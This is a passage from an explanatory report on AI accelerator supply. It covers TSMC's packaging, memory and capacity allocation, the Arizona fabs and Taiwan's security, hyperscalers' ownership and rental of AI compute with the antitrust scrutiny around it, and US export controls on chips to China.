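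Real production is a little more flexible, because companies hold inventory and designers can change a chip's design. Using six memory stacks instead of eight would raise the memory limit in the first row from 160,000 to about 213,000, but each chip could only hold a smaller model and would read its weights more slowly.

The packaging limit also depends on how large the accelerators are. TSMC now makes packages of roughly 4,300 mm², about five times the area that a lithography machine can expose at once, and is developing versions with nine and fourteen times that exposure area. By area alone, a 300 mm wafer has room for at most 16 interposers of the current size or five of the largest. A packaging line that handles the same number of wafers would therefore produce less than a third as many packages at the largest size, though each would hold more silicon. TSMC is also developing a method,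 CoPoS, that wastes less material at the edges by using rectangular panels instead of round wafers.

In July, TechSpot described CoWoS packaging as one of the biggest constraints on accelerator production. Memory is also scarce, as Nvidia's huge advance orders show. SK Hynix and Samsung make most of their high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in South Korea, while Micron has memory factories in Taiwan, Japan and the United States. HBM therefore depends on Taiwan less than the other two inputs do, but SK Hynix relies on TSMC for the logic die at the bottom of its HBM4 stacks, and most finished stacks go to TSMC's packaging lines.

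Samsung is the only one of the three foundries that also makes HBM, so it can offer customers the processor die, memory and packaging together. This could be an advantage if its yields become good enough.

### Who gets the scarce capacity?

TSMC publishes no rule for dividing its capacity among customers. It collects forecasts from them, but Wei acknowledges that the total would overstate real demand. Customers have a reason to inflate their forecasts. Suppose they need 120 units in total, the foundry can make 100, and it fills five-sixths of every order. A customer that needs 10 units then orders 12, hoping to receive 10. If everyone does this, total orders rise to 144 and the foundry fills only 69% of each. The customer gets 8.3 units, the same as if nobody had inflated their orders, and the foundry loses its best information about how much capacity to build.

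TSMC therefore checks demand for itself. 박 reports that the company looks at cloud companies' spending and finances, progress on their data centres, and whether they will have electricity. It has also sent teams to the United States to check power supply and construction. TSMC concludes that demand still exceeds supply, and expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. Its total capacity has historically grown by less than 10% a year, and most of the new capacity will go to advanced processes.

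These checks probably favour large, well-financed buyers that can show they have a building and a power connection. Such buyers can also sign long commitments and order enough to fill a production line. TSMC's strong position also affects prices. 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價* (2026) reports that TSMC sets wafer prices by technology and place of production. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, cites people in the supply chain who heard TSMC assert its bargaining power more openly in its October earnings call.

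A small customer needs few wafers. At 40 good dies per wafer, a start-up that wants 10,000 single-die chips needs 250 wafers, which is less than five hours of output for a fab with a capacity of 40,000 wafers a month. The start-up's difficulty is getting a place in the queue, support from the foundry's engineers, and packaging and memory for the same month. If the packaging or memory is late, the finished dies have to wait.

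Small firms can work around this by sharing a set of masks with other designers for their first test chips, ordering through a design service company such as Alchip, or using an older process. Bitmain's orders for mining chips gave it a higher standing at TSMC than its AI sales alone would have.

TSMC has good reason to expand, because customers it can't supply may go to Samsung or Intel. Wei said in October that he did not want to leave business opportunities to others. But a new fab takes years to build, so expanding does little to help a designer who needs chips next year.

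### The Arizona factories

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 as a $12 billion project. It raised its planned investment to more than $65 billion by April 2024, to $165 billion in March 2025 and to $265 billion in July 2026. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) links the July increase to a January 2026 trade and investment deal between the United States and Taiwan.

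On 4 December 2026, at a groundbreaking ceremony in Phoenix, Wei announced an additional $100 billion, and President Trump said that this brought TSMC's total investment to $365 billion. TSMC later said that Wei had meant the money announced in July and that its official investment was still $265 billion, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026). The $365 billion total therefore appears to count the July increase twice, but a White House official repeated it anyway.

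All these totals are plans, and TSMC says the pace will depend on demand. The state of the individual plants is a better guide to what Arizona can make:

| Plant | Technology | State in late 2026 | Expected production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fab | 4 nm | In volume production | Since late 2024 |
| Second fab | 3 nm | Installing equipment | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Third fab | 2 nm and 1.6 nm | Equipment due in September 2027 | Between 2028 and 2030 |
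| Fourth fab | Not given | Early site work | Not given |
| Fifth phase | Not given | Groundbreaking on 4 December | Not given |
| First packaging plant | CoWoS and 3D stacking | Groundbreaking in early 2026 | Before 2029 |

TSMC's first Arizona fab has settled doubts about whether the company could manufacture in the United States. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reports that the fab now contributes to profits. Deutscher (2026), in *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure*, reports that its output of Apple chips will pass 100 million by the end of the year. Nvidia has also used the fab for Blackwell GPUs.

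Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026) reports that in January 2026 TSMC moved the start date of its second Arizona fab from 2028 to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner. TSMC later narrowed the date to the third quarter of 2027. Qualifying the production lines and increasing output can take up to a year after the equipment is installed, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab, Eyes 3Q26 Tool Install* (2025). If most of the equipment arrives in the last quarter of 2026 and this work takes a full year, TSMC would miss its target.

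Manufacturing abroad also costs more. TSMC expects its overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points over the next few years, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion* (2026). TSMC can afford this because its margin is about 66%.

The full plan is for 12 fabs and packaging plants in total, plus a research centre. The Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026) counts ten fabs and two packaging plants. TSMC is less specific, saying that the July money will pay for both kinds of plant.

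### What stays in Taiwan

The newest processes still start in Taiwan. TSMC began 3 nm volume production there at the end of 2022, and Arizona will follow almost five years later, when its second fab opens. Volume production of 2 nm chips began in Taiwan in late 2025 and could begin in Arizona as little as three years later.

Taiwanese law helps preserve the gap. In 2025 the parliament barred TSMC from exporting its most advanced process and required government approval for its investments abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC starts construction its 1.6nm and 2nm-capable U.S. fab*. Once A14 is in production in Taiwan, which TSMC plans for 2028, the company may make 2 nm and 1.6 nm chips in Arizona. TSMC now says its Phoenix site will eventually support A14 too, but it hasn't given a date. That would fit the law if Taiwan had a newer process by then.

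Packaging is the more immediate problem for AI. *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (Phoenix Business Journal, 2026) reports that TSMC aims to offer CoWoS in Arizona before 2029. Until then, accelerator dies made in Phoenix generally have to go to Taiwan for packaging, unless another company can do the work. In the earlier example, Arizona adds to G but not to P. If Taiwan's packaging lines stopped, the American fab could keep making dies but could finish few accelerators.

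Most of TSMC's research is also in Taiwan. Over the next few years the company intends to build 13 plants there for advanced chips and packaging, and five or six abroad, so about 70% of the new plants would be in Taiwan. TSMC's Arizona plants make a complete stop in production less likely, but they won't replace Taiwan's output this decade.

### Do the factories protect Taiwan or endanger it?

The journalist Craig Addison popularised the idea of a "silicon shield" in a 2001 book. The argument is that China needs Taiwan's chips, so attacking the island would damage its own economy. The United States and its allies also need the chips, which gives them a reason to defend Taiwan.

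An invader of Taiwan couldn't expect to capture a working chip industry. TSMC's then chairman, Mark Liu, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would leave the fabs inoperable because they depend on constant contact with foreign suppliers of materials, spare parts and software. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could also disable its machines remotely.

Others argue that the industry makes Taiwan a more attractive target. Control of the island would give China influence over a product its rivals need, and even destroying the fabs might hurt the United States more than China. US export controls strengthen this argument, because the fewer advanced chips China can buy from TSMC, the less it loses if TSMC stops making them. The controls therefore weaken the first part of the shield but not the second.

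Chip production in Arizona may weaken the second part, because the United States would have less economic reason to defend Taiwan if it had its own supply. Some Taiwanese critics oppose the move for this reason. The effect should be small while packaging and the newest processes remain in Taiwan, but would grow if the full plan went ahead.

In a 2021 article, *Broken Nest*, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan deter a Chinese invasion by threatening to destroy TSMC's facilities. China may not believe the threat, since Taiwan would be wrecking its own most valuable industry. The threat would also fail if Chinese leaders cared much more about controlling Taiwan than about chips.

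The two arguments differ mainly on how much chips influence Beijing. China claimed Taiwan decades before TSMC existed, so the industry can't be the main motive for an attack. For the same reason, the risk of losing it may not prevent one. Chips probably affect the timing and method of any pressure more than its aim. They may deter a sudden invasion better than a partial blockade, which China could tighten or relax. A blockade could still stop the fabs without damaging them, because Taiwan imports almost all its energy and stores only a couple of weeks' supply of natural gas.

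In 2021, Boston Consulting Group and the US Semiconductor Industry Association published an estimate of what a disruption would cost. Rhodium Group published one in 2022 and Bloomberg Economics in 2024.

| Estimate | Scenario | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Boston Consulting Group, 2021 | Taiwan's foundries stop for a year | About $490 billion in lost revenue for electronics makers |
| Rhodium Group, 2022 | Blockade of Taiwan | More than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk |
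| Bloomberg Economics, 2024 | Blockade of Taiwan | About 5% of world output in the first year |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2024 | War over Taiwan | About $10 trillion, or 10% of world output |

Boston Consulting Group's estimate counts only the revenue of companies that make electronic devices, whereas Bloomberg's war scenario also includes lost trade and financial shocks that would occur even if Taiwan made no chips. All the estimates predate most of the growth in AI spending. High-performance computing, which includes AI, now accounts for 68% of TSMC's revenue, so a stoppage today would disrupt data centre construction much more than it would have when the estimates were made.

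Bloomberg's estimate implies that even a 1% annual chance of war would mean an expected loss of $100 billion a year, as much as the July addition to the Arizona plan. Chip buyers bear only a small part of that loss, so they will pay for less spare capacity outside Taiwan than governments would want. New fabs also couldn't prevent most of the other damage from a war. Boston Consulting Group estimated that replacing Taiwan's foundry capacity elsewhere would take at least three years and $350 billion, but it made that estimate before a single 2 nm fab cost $25 billion or more.

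## What happens to access when cloud companies own and design the chips?

TSMC and the memory makers limit how many accelerators can be made, but a few cloud companies decide who can use most of them. These cloud companies install the chips in their data centres and rent out part of the capacity. Google and Amazon also design accelerators, and several cloud companies develop AI models that compete with their customers' models.

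Vertical integration means that one company works at several successive steps of production. It can make computing cheaper, because fewer companies add a profit margin along the way. It also gives the company a reason to withhold capacity from a rival.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) raised their share of the world's AI computing capacity from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, the last quarter in its data. In a newsletter, Epoch AI gives lower figures, about 60% and two-thirds, so the rise is better supported than the exact shares.

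Google owns the most AI compute, equivalent to about 5 million H100s, or a quarter of the total. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* attributes around three-quarters of Google's capacity to its own TPUs, whereas the other four hyperscalers rely mainly on Nvidia. All Chinese companies together own just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rent abroad.

Epoch AI gets these figures by dividing its estimates of chip sales among the buyers. Nvidia's chips are the hardest to divide, because the company has many customers and often sells through server makers. Its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data centre revenue, and Epoch AI splits that half using analysts' estimates. The research firm Omdia, for example, estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia chips in 2024 and Meta bought 224,000. Epoch AI then checks whether the results fit each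 company's capital spending. It estimates that Microsoft accounted for 21% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in 2025, Meta for about 13%, Amazon and Google for about 9% each, and Oracle for 7% to 8%.

Epoch AI assigns every TPU to Google and every Trainium chip to Amazon. That was reasonable for 2025, but it will overstate Google's share from 2026 on unless Epoch AI subtracts the TPUs that Google now sells. The data also leave out the far smaller number of chips that Microsoft and Meta design.

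"Ownership" here means control more than legal title, since outside investors own part of some data centres. Chip sellers record a sale when they deliver to a server assembler, so some of the counted chips were not yet running. The H100-equivalent measures only peak 8-bit speed. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold.

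Epoch AI thinks the most important chip owners outside the big five and China are "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that specialise in AI. The largest, CoreWeave, has 850 megawatts of active data centre capacity. Other owners include businesses that buy their own chips and research organisations such as the US national laboratories.

### Who uses them

A company can use far more computing capacity than it owns. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five leading AI developers used in December 2025 for research, training and inference:

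| Developer | Central estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% range | Main source of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Mostly parent company |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Parent company |

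OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the heaviest users, own almost none of these chips. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google in 2025 and added CoreWeave and SpaceX in 2026.

The figure for OpenAI starts from the company's statement that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the power draw of an H100, with its share of the server and other equipment, at about 1,450 watts. That would be enough power for about 1.3 million H100s. A GB200, a Blackwell chip, draws about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.53 H100s, so using only GB200s would have given OpenAI the equivalent of about 2.3 million H100s. Epoch AI assumes a mix of chips that follows Nvidia's sales, which gives the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s. A second method, based on OpenAI's reported cloud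 spending of $16.3 billion, gives 1.64 million.

The other estimates are less certain. The estimate for Anthropic rests largely on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, and OpenAI had an interest in making its competitor look small. Google says about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, but it doesn't say how it divides the rest between DeepMind and services such as advertising.

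The central estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), designers had sold about 20 million by then, of which perhaps 16 million were running if installation takes three months. In that case, the five developers would have used 38% of what was running. If installation takes six months, only about 12 million were running, and the share rises to 51%.

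Both renters have since grown quickly. Anthropic's spending on computing reportedly rose from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the third quarter at nearly $10 billion. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026, triple its 2025 budget.

Renting may also become less dominant. Klein (2026) observes in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* that AI developers are becoming hyperscalers. Anthropic's debt-financed purchase of TPU systems and OpenAI's Jalapeño chip are steps in that direction.

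### One profit margin or two

Suppose one company designs a chip, a cloud company rents it out, and neither has a competitor. Customers' demand is P = 10 − Q, where P is the price and Q is the quantity, and each unit costs 2 to make. The designer sells the chip to the cloud company at a wholesale price w.

Each extra unit adds 10 − 2Q to the cloud company's revenue, because it has to lower its price on all units to sell one more. It therefore buys until 10 − 2Q = w, which gives Q = (10 − w)/2. The designer's profit is

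(w − 2)(10 − w)/2

and is highest when w is halfway between 2 and 10, at 6. The cloud company then buys 2 units and sells them at 8. Economists call this a double mark-up, because the cloud company adds its margin to a price that already contains the designer's.

If the two companies merge, the chip costs the merged company 2 instead of 6. It expands output until marginal revenue, 10 − 2Q, equals 2, so it sells 4 units at a price of 6.

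| | Two monopolies | One integrated monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 2 | 4 |
| Price | 8 | 6 |
| Combined profit | 8 + 4 = 12 | 16 |
| Customers' gain | 2 | 8 |

The last row is the difference between what customers were willing to pay and what they paid. Both sides are better off after the merger, but competition at both levels would help customers more, with 8 units sold at a price of 2.

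The companies can get the same result by contract, without merging. The designer could sell each chip at its cost of 2 and charge a fixed fee. The cloud company would then sell 4 units and earn 16 before the fee, so any fee between 8 and 12 leaves both better off than before. Large orders with volume discounts work in a similar way. Competition among cloud companies also reduces the second margin, which leaves less for integration to remove.

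Scarcity matters even more in the current market. If the foundry can deliver only 2 units, customers bid the price up to 8 whether or not the companies have merged. The merged company makes the same profit of 12 that the two companies made combined, and its customers gain nothing. Google avoids Nvidia's large margin by using its own TPUs, but it can keep the saving as long as customers compete for every available chip. TSMC, the memory makers and Google's design partners still take their own margins.

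### When the supplier is also a competitor

Foreclosure means a company uses its control of an input to weaken a rival that needs it. A cloud company could refuse to rent its chips to a rival, but it could also ration them, charge the rival more or give it the newest chips last.

An owner that refuses to rent chips to a rival loses rental income, so refusing pays only if enough of the rival's customers move to the owner's own AI service. In the following invented example, the owner earns $1 from each chip-hour it rents out and $4 from each chip-hour it uses for its own service. It can already serve all its customers, and half of the customers the rival can no longer serve switch to the owner.

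| For each chip-hour refused | Plenty of chips | Shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Share the rival replaces elsewhere | 90% | 30% |
| Chip-hours the owner uses for customers who switch | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Profit from those customers | $0.20 | $1.40 |
| Profit from renting the remainder to others | $0 | $0.65 |
| Rental profit given up | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Net effect on the owner | −$0.80 | +$1.05 |

A shortage gives a cloud company more reason to refuse to rent chips to a rival, because the rival can't easily find other chips and the company can easily find another customer. It also limits access by stopping the removal of a double mark-up from lowering prices.

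### Google and SpaceX as landlords

Several companies rent capacity to direct competitors. Google leases TPUs to Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Google's Gemini, and signed a cloud agreement with OpenAI in 2025. SpaceX has agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data centre with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. SpaceX also rents capacity to Google.

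These deals are good evidence that cloud companies won't refuse access outright. Anthropic can make Amazon, Google and Nvidia-based clouds compete for its business, so a refusal by one of them would do limited damage. Amazon also needs Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that Trainium2 chips made up about half of Anthropic's computing by power use at the end of 2025, and that Anthropic used about 58% of all Trainium2 capacity. If Anthropic left, Amazon would struggle to replace that demand quickly.

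Favouritism is harder to rule out. Outsiders can't see whether Google gives DeepMind the newest TPUs first, or how long an outside customer waits. The prices are mostly secret too. Anthropic will pay SpaceX up to $15 billion a year, which comes to

$15,000,000,000 / (300,000 × 8,760 hours) ≈ $5.71

per H100-equivalent hour if the payment covers Colossus 1 alone. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic paid about $1.95. If the capacity in Colossus 2 is as large again, the price falls to about $2.85. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium, which would fit a tenant in urgent need. SpaceX also has less reason to hold back chips while demand for its own models is modest, and that could change if they catch up.

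### Rental prices and long contracts

One-year rental prices for an H100 fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to just over $2 during 2024. Hourly GPU prices then rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to demand from OpenAI and Anthropic. The hyperscalers' share of capacity was higher at the end of 2025 than in early 2024, so ownership alone cannot explain why prices first fell and then rose. The balance between new chips and new demand probably mattered more.

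Anthropic's costs are weak evidence that integrated clouds pass on their savings. Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, about 42% as much as OpenAI, yet by the central estimates it had 68% as much capacity at the end of the year. Amazon and Google may have charged less for their own chips than other clouds charged for Nvidia's. But Anthropic may also have added most of its capacity late in the year, so that little of the cost fell in 2025, or the OpenAI memo may be wrong about Anthropic's size.

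OpenAI reportedly rents mostly under contracts that run for several years. A long contract protects the tenant from losing its chips to a higher bidder or to the owner's own AI division, and gives the owner enough certainty to build the data centre. But it also takes capacity off the market before the data centre opens, so a start-up that wants chips for three months has to choose from what is left. The start-up also pays the full increase when prices rise, while a tenant with a fixed price pays the same until renewal.

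### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Amazon agreed in 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, starting with $1.25 billion for a minority stake. Anthropic is now the main outside user of Amazon's chips. Google has also invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in OpenAI. Critics call such arrangements circular because some of the money returns to the investor as revenue.

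Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion in a developer, which spends $3 billion of it on the investor's cloud. The cloud company reports $3 billion of extra sales, paid for with its own money. It has spent a net $1 billion in cash, plus the cost of providing the service, and owns shares in the developer. This may be an excellent investment if the developer succeeds, but if it fails, the cloud company loses both the sales and the value of its shares.

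Cen and colleagues note that a closed loop in the AI supply chain can be a sign of a healthy, self-sustaining industry, but can also indicate concentration or an attempt to inflate market value. The loop alone doesn't show which is the case, and it would be more useful to know whether the developer's own customers eventually pay for the computing. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which suggests that much of its demand no longer depends on investors.

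The investments have mixed effects on access. A cloud company that owns part of a developer loses money if it denies that developer chips, so it is less likely to do so. Cloud companies also earn money by selling their customers' models. In 2025 Anthropic paid its cloud partners $360 million, or 8% of its revenue, as their share of sales made through them. A developer without such a backer lacks both the investment and this protection, and it competes for the remaining capacity against companies whose cloud providers profit from their success.

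### Universities, start-ups and poorer countries

A small user can rent a few accelerators without signing a long contract. At an illustrative $2.20 an hour for each H100, a research group that rents eight for 30 days pays about $12,700. A start-up that rents 1,000 for the same period pays about $1.6 million, and a 30% price rise would add roughly $475,000 to its bill. The research group can still do useful work, but neither it nor the start-up is close to the scale of the leading developers.

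Princeton University announced a cluster of 300 H100s in 2024, which was large for a university. OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 was about 5,800 times as large. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal et al., 2024) surveyed academic researchers about their hardware and tested what it could do. It reproduced a language model with 1 billion weights in 18 days on four GPUs, whereas the original developers had used 64 GPUs for three days. Careful engineering can therefore make up for some of the gap, but not for the largest models, which have hundreds of times as many weights and far more training data.

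Governments and companies offer some help with access. The US National AI Research Resource began as a pilot in January 2024 and gives researchers time on public and donated machines. The European Union gives start-ups access to its supercomputers through centres it calls AI Factories. Google lets academics apply for free use of TPUs, which also teaches them to write software for its chips. All these programmes ration access by application, so applicants have to explain their projects in advance and wait.

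The chips are also concentrated in a few countries. The New York Times, citing Oxford University research, reported in June 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, describes more than 60 very large sites in operation or under construction in July 2026, of which China had three. The 60-plus sites together represent about 12 million H100-equivalents, roughly 27% of the world's deployed capacity. That implies a world total of about 44 million, though that total may be too high if the 12 million includes unfinished sites.

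Companies in a country without such sites can rent from abroad, but they pay in foreign currency and depend on the laws of the owner's country. Some governments therefore support domestic capacity, which Nvidia calls "sovereign AI". These projects made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. Epoch AI finds that companies seem to own most of them, so a sovereign project may only give the country another company to rent from.

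India has gone further than most poorer countries in widening access to AI chips. Its government said in 2025 that it had secured about 38,000 GPUs from private providers, which start-ups and researchers could rent at a subsidised ₹65 (less than a dollar) an hour. The subsidy makes the chips affordable for those who qualify, but the whole pool, meant for a country of 1.4 billion people, has fewer chips than a single large American data centre.

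The largest renters may take a growing share of the world's capacity. In an example by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of it and quadruple their computing every year, while the world total triples. Their share after t years is then

s(t) = 20% × (4/3)^t

which doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% in just under five. Everyone else's share would fall from 80% to 20%. But because the total would be about 200 times as large by then, everyone else would still have around 50 times as much computing as at the start. Epoch AI doubts that such growth can last, since annual spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion. If total supply grew more slowly while the two companies kept expanding, the others could lose capacity in absolute terms.

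### What competition authorities have done

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has studied the cloud partnerships most closely. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to provide information, and a year later its staff published a report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*. The staff found that the cloud companies had received a share of the developers' revenue or profits, certain rights to be consulted and some exclusive rights. The developers had to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud and got discounted computing in return.

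The report raised concerns that other developers might find it harder to get computing and skilled staff, that the partners might find it harder to switch clouds, and that the cloud companies might learn technical and commercial secrets that their competitors couldn't see. It did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. Since then, being locked in to one cloud has become a less pressing concern, at least for the two largest developers. OpenAI has added Oracle, Google and Amazon as suppliers, and Anthropic has added CoreWeave and SpaceX. The concern about other developers' access has not eased in the same way, because OpenAI and Anthropic have taken so much of the new capacity.

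Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in 2024 that it could not review Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic as mergers, and reached the same conclusion about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in March 2025. These decisions concern the authority's powers, so they don't show that the deals are harmless. In July 2025 an inquiry group at the authority found that competition in cloud services was not working well and recommended further investigation of Amazon and Microsoft.

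The US Department of Justice is conducting an antitrust inquiry into Nvidia. According to Hess (2026), in *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition*, the department has been investigating the company's broader practices for years and is now also reviewing its planned purchase of Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026) reports that two sources told Reuters about the review and that CNBC separately confirmed it. The department has declined to comment.

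The main question about Nvidia's planned $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face is whether Nvidia would control an important distribution point for AI, according to Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. Hugging Face could, for example, make models easier to run on Nvidia's chips than on a competitor's. Nvidia says Hugging Face will continue to support other chip and cloud companies, and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

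Nvidia's sales methods bear more directly on access. 鲍, in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, a Chinese account of the Reuters report, says officials are asking whether Nvidia offered customers larger allotments of chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. In a shortage, a larger allotment can be worth more to a customer than a discount, so a seller that set such terms could extend its market power from accelerators to other products without owning a cloud business. The questions are not evidence that Nvidia did this, and many such inquiries end without a lawsuit.

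The Groq agreement is also under scrutiny. Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence and hired several of Groq's executives, while Groq remained formally independent. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia's licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) puts the price at $17 billion and says officials are investigating whether Nvidia chose this structure to avoid antitrust scrutiny. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia's $20 Billion Groq Deal Queried by Warren, Blumenthal* (2026) gives the price as $20 billion in its title and reports that the two senators raised the same suspicion in March. A letter from senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal cites a January statement by the FTC chair that the commission would review deals in which a large company hires a start-up's key staff instead of buying the start-up.

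Regulators in France and China have also scrutinized Nvidia. The French competition authority warned in June 2024 about the industry's dependence on CUDA and about Nvidia's investments in clouds such as CoreWeave. In September 2025, China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated the conditions of its 2020 purchase of the networking company Mellanox. Those conditions barred Nvidia from making Chinese customers buy its accelerators and networking equipment together, the same practice that American officials are now asking about. Beijing announced the finding during trade talks with Washington, so the case may not be purely about competition.

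## How does the United States control where chips go, and does it work?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, runs US export controls and can use them to block chip sales abroad. Since October 2022 exporters have needed a BIS licence to send the most powerful AI accelerators to China. In November 2026 BIS extended the controls to foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

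The controls have probably left China with much less computing power than it would otherwise own. But some buyers have evaded them, and the US government has tightened and loosened them so often that their effect is hard to measure.

### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

Congress gave BIS its current powers in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS can restrict a product because of what it is, where it is going, who will receive it or what the recipient will do with it. If any of these restrictions applies, the exporter needs a licence. Officials either judge applications case by case or start from a presumption of denial, which means they normally refuse the licence.

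For accelerators, the main technical test is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

The H100 does about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second or 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations, so its TPP is about 16,000 either way. Any data centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under the strictest controls. That limit is just below the TPP of Nvidia's A100 (4,992), which was the company's leading accelerator until the H100 replaced it in 2022.

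The Entity List restricts sales by recipient. A committee of officials from several departments decides which organisations to list, and an exporter then needs a licence to send them controlled goods, even goods that other buyers in the same country can get without one. In September 2025 BIS applied the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations, but it suspended this change in November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extends the suspension until 10 January 2027.

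These rules would achieve little if they applied only to goods leaving the United States, because TSMC makes most accelerators in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule extends American controls to a foreign-made product if certain American technology or software went into it, or if the factory depends on equipment that is itself a product of American technology. Suppose a Chinese firm designs an accelerator with American software and orders it from TSMC, which uses American machines. TSMC would need an American licence to send the chip from Taiwan to China, even though the chip would never enter the United States.

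TSMC has a strong reason to comply, because the US government could otherwise cut off its supply of machines and spare parts. Much of the rule's force therefore comes from the concentration of chipmaking equipment and design software in a few American firms.

Some controls apply only if the exporter has "knowledge" of a forbidden use or recipient. In export law, knowledge includes being aware that such a use or recipient is highly probable, so a company can't protect itself by ignoring warning signs. A criminal conviction requires proof that the violation was wilful, which is harder to establish.

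### The reasons the government gives

When BIS introduced the controls in October 2022, it said China was using advanced computing to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and to make faster military decisions. It also cited human rights abuses, including the use of AI to monitor and track citizens. In a later statement about the 2023 rules, BIS again described the restricted chips as critical for military advantage.

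BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule, adds cyber-espionage, "algorithmic theft" and disinformation to the list of threats. It uses "super intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", because an executive order requires it. The new term doesn't limit the rule to systems more capable than people.

BIS applies its controls on the most powerful chips to all Chinese companies, not only military buyers, because the same accelerator can train a weapons system or a shopping assistant, and a civilian company can pass its chips or models on to the military. The controls also serve the broader aim of American leadership in AI. The January 2026 rule on Nvidia's H200 refers to the national security benefits of that leadership, which would justify slowing China's civilian AI industry too.

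### From the 2022 controls to the H200

The first rule, in October 2022, covered a chip only if it had both a high TPP and fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100 but had slower links. Chinese companies could buy them legally for about a year.

National Law Review's *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying and Reinforcing the Restrictions* summarises three rules that BIS released in October 2023, which covered chips, chipmaking equipment and additions to the Entity List. BIS dropped the test for link speed and added one for performance density, which is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres. The new test covers smaller chips that buyers could combine into a powerful system.

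Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,370 on a die of 814 mm². Its density was 2,370 / 814, or about 2.9, and a chip of that density needed a licence only if its TPP was 2,400 or more. But the H20's memory was at least as fast as the H100's, so the chip was much better at generating answers for users than you would expect from its TPP. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too. That summer the government agreed to let sales resume in return for 15% of the revenue.

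Memory itself came under control in December 2024, when BIS restricted exports of certain high-bandwidth memory.

The most ambitious rule was BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It required a licence to export advanced chips almost anywhere, but close allies could still buy freely. Most other countries each got a quota equivalent to about 50,000 H100s (790 million TPP) until the end of 2027, with some exemptions. The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed AI models.

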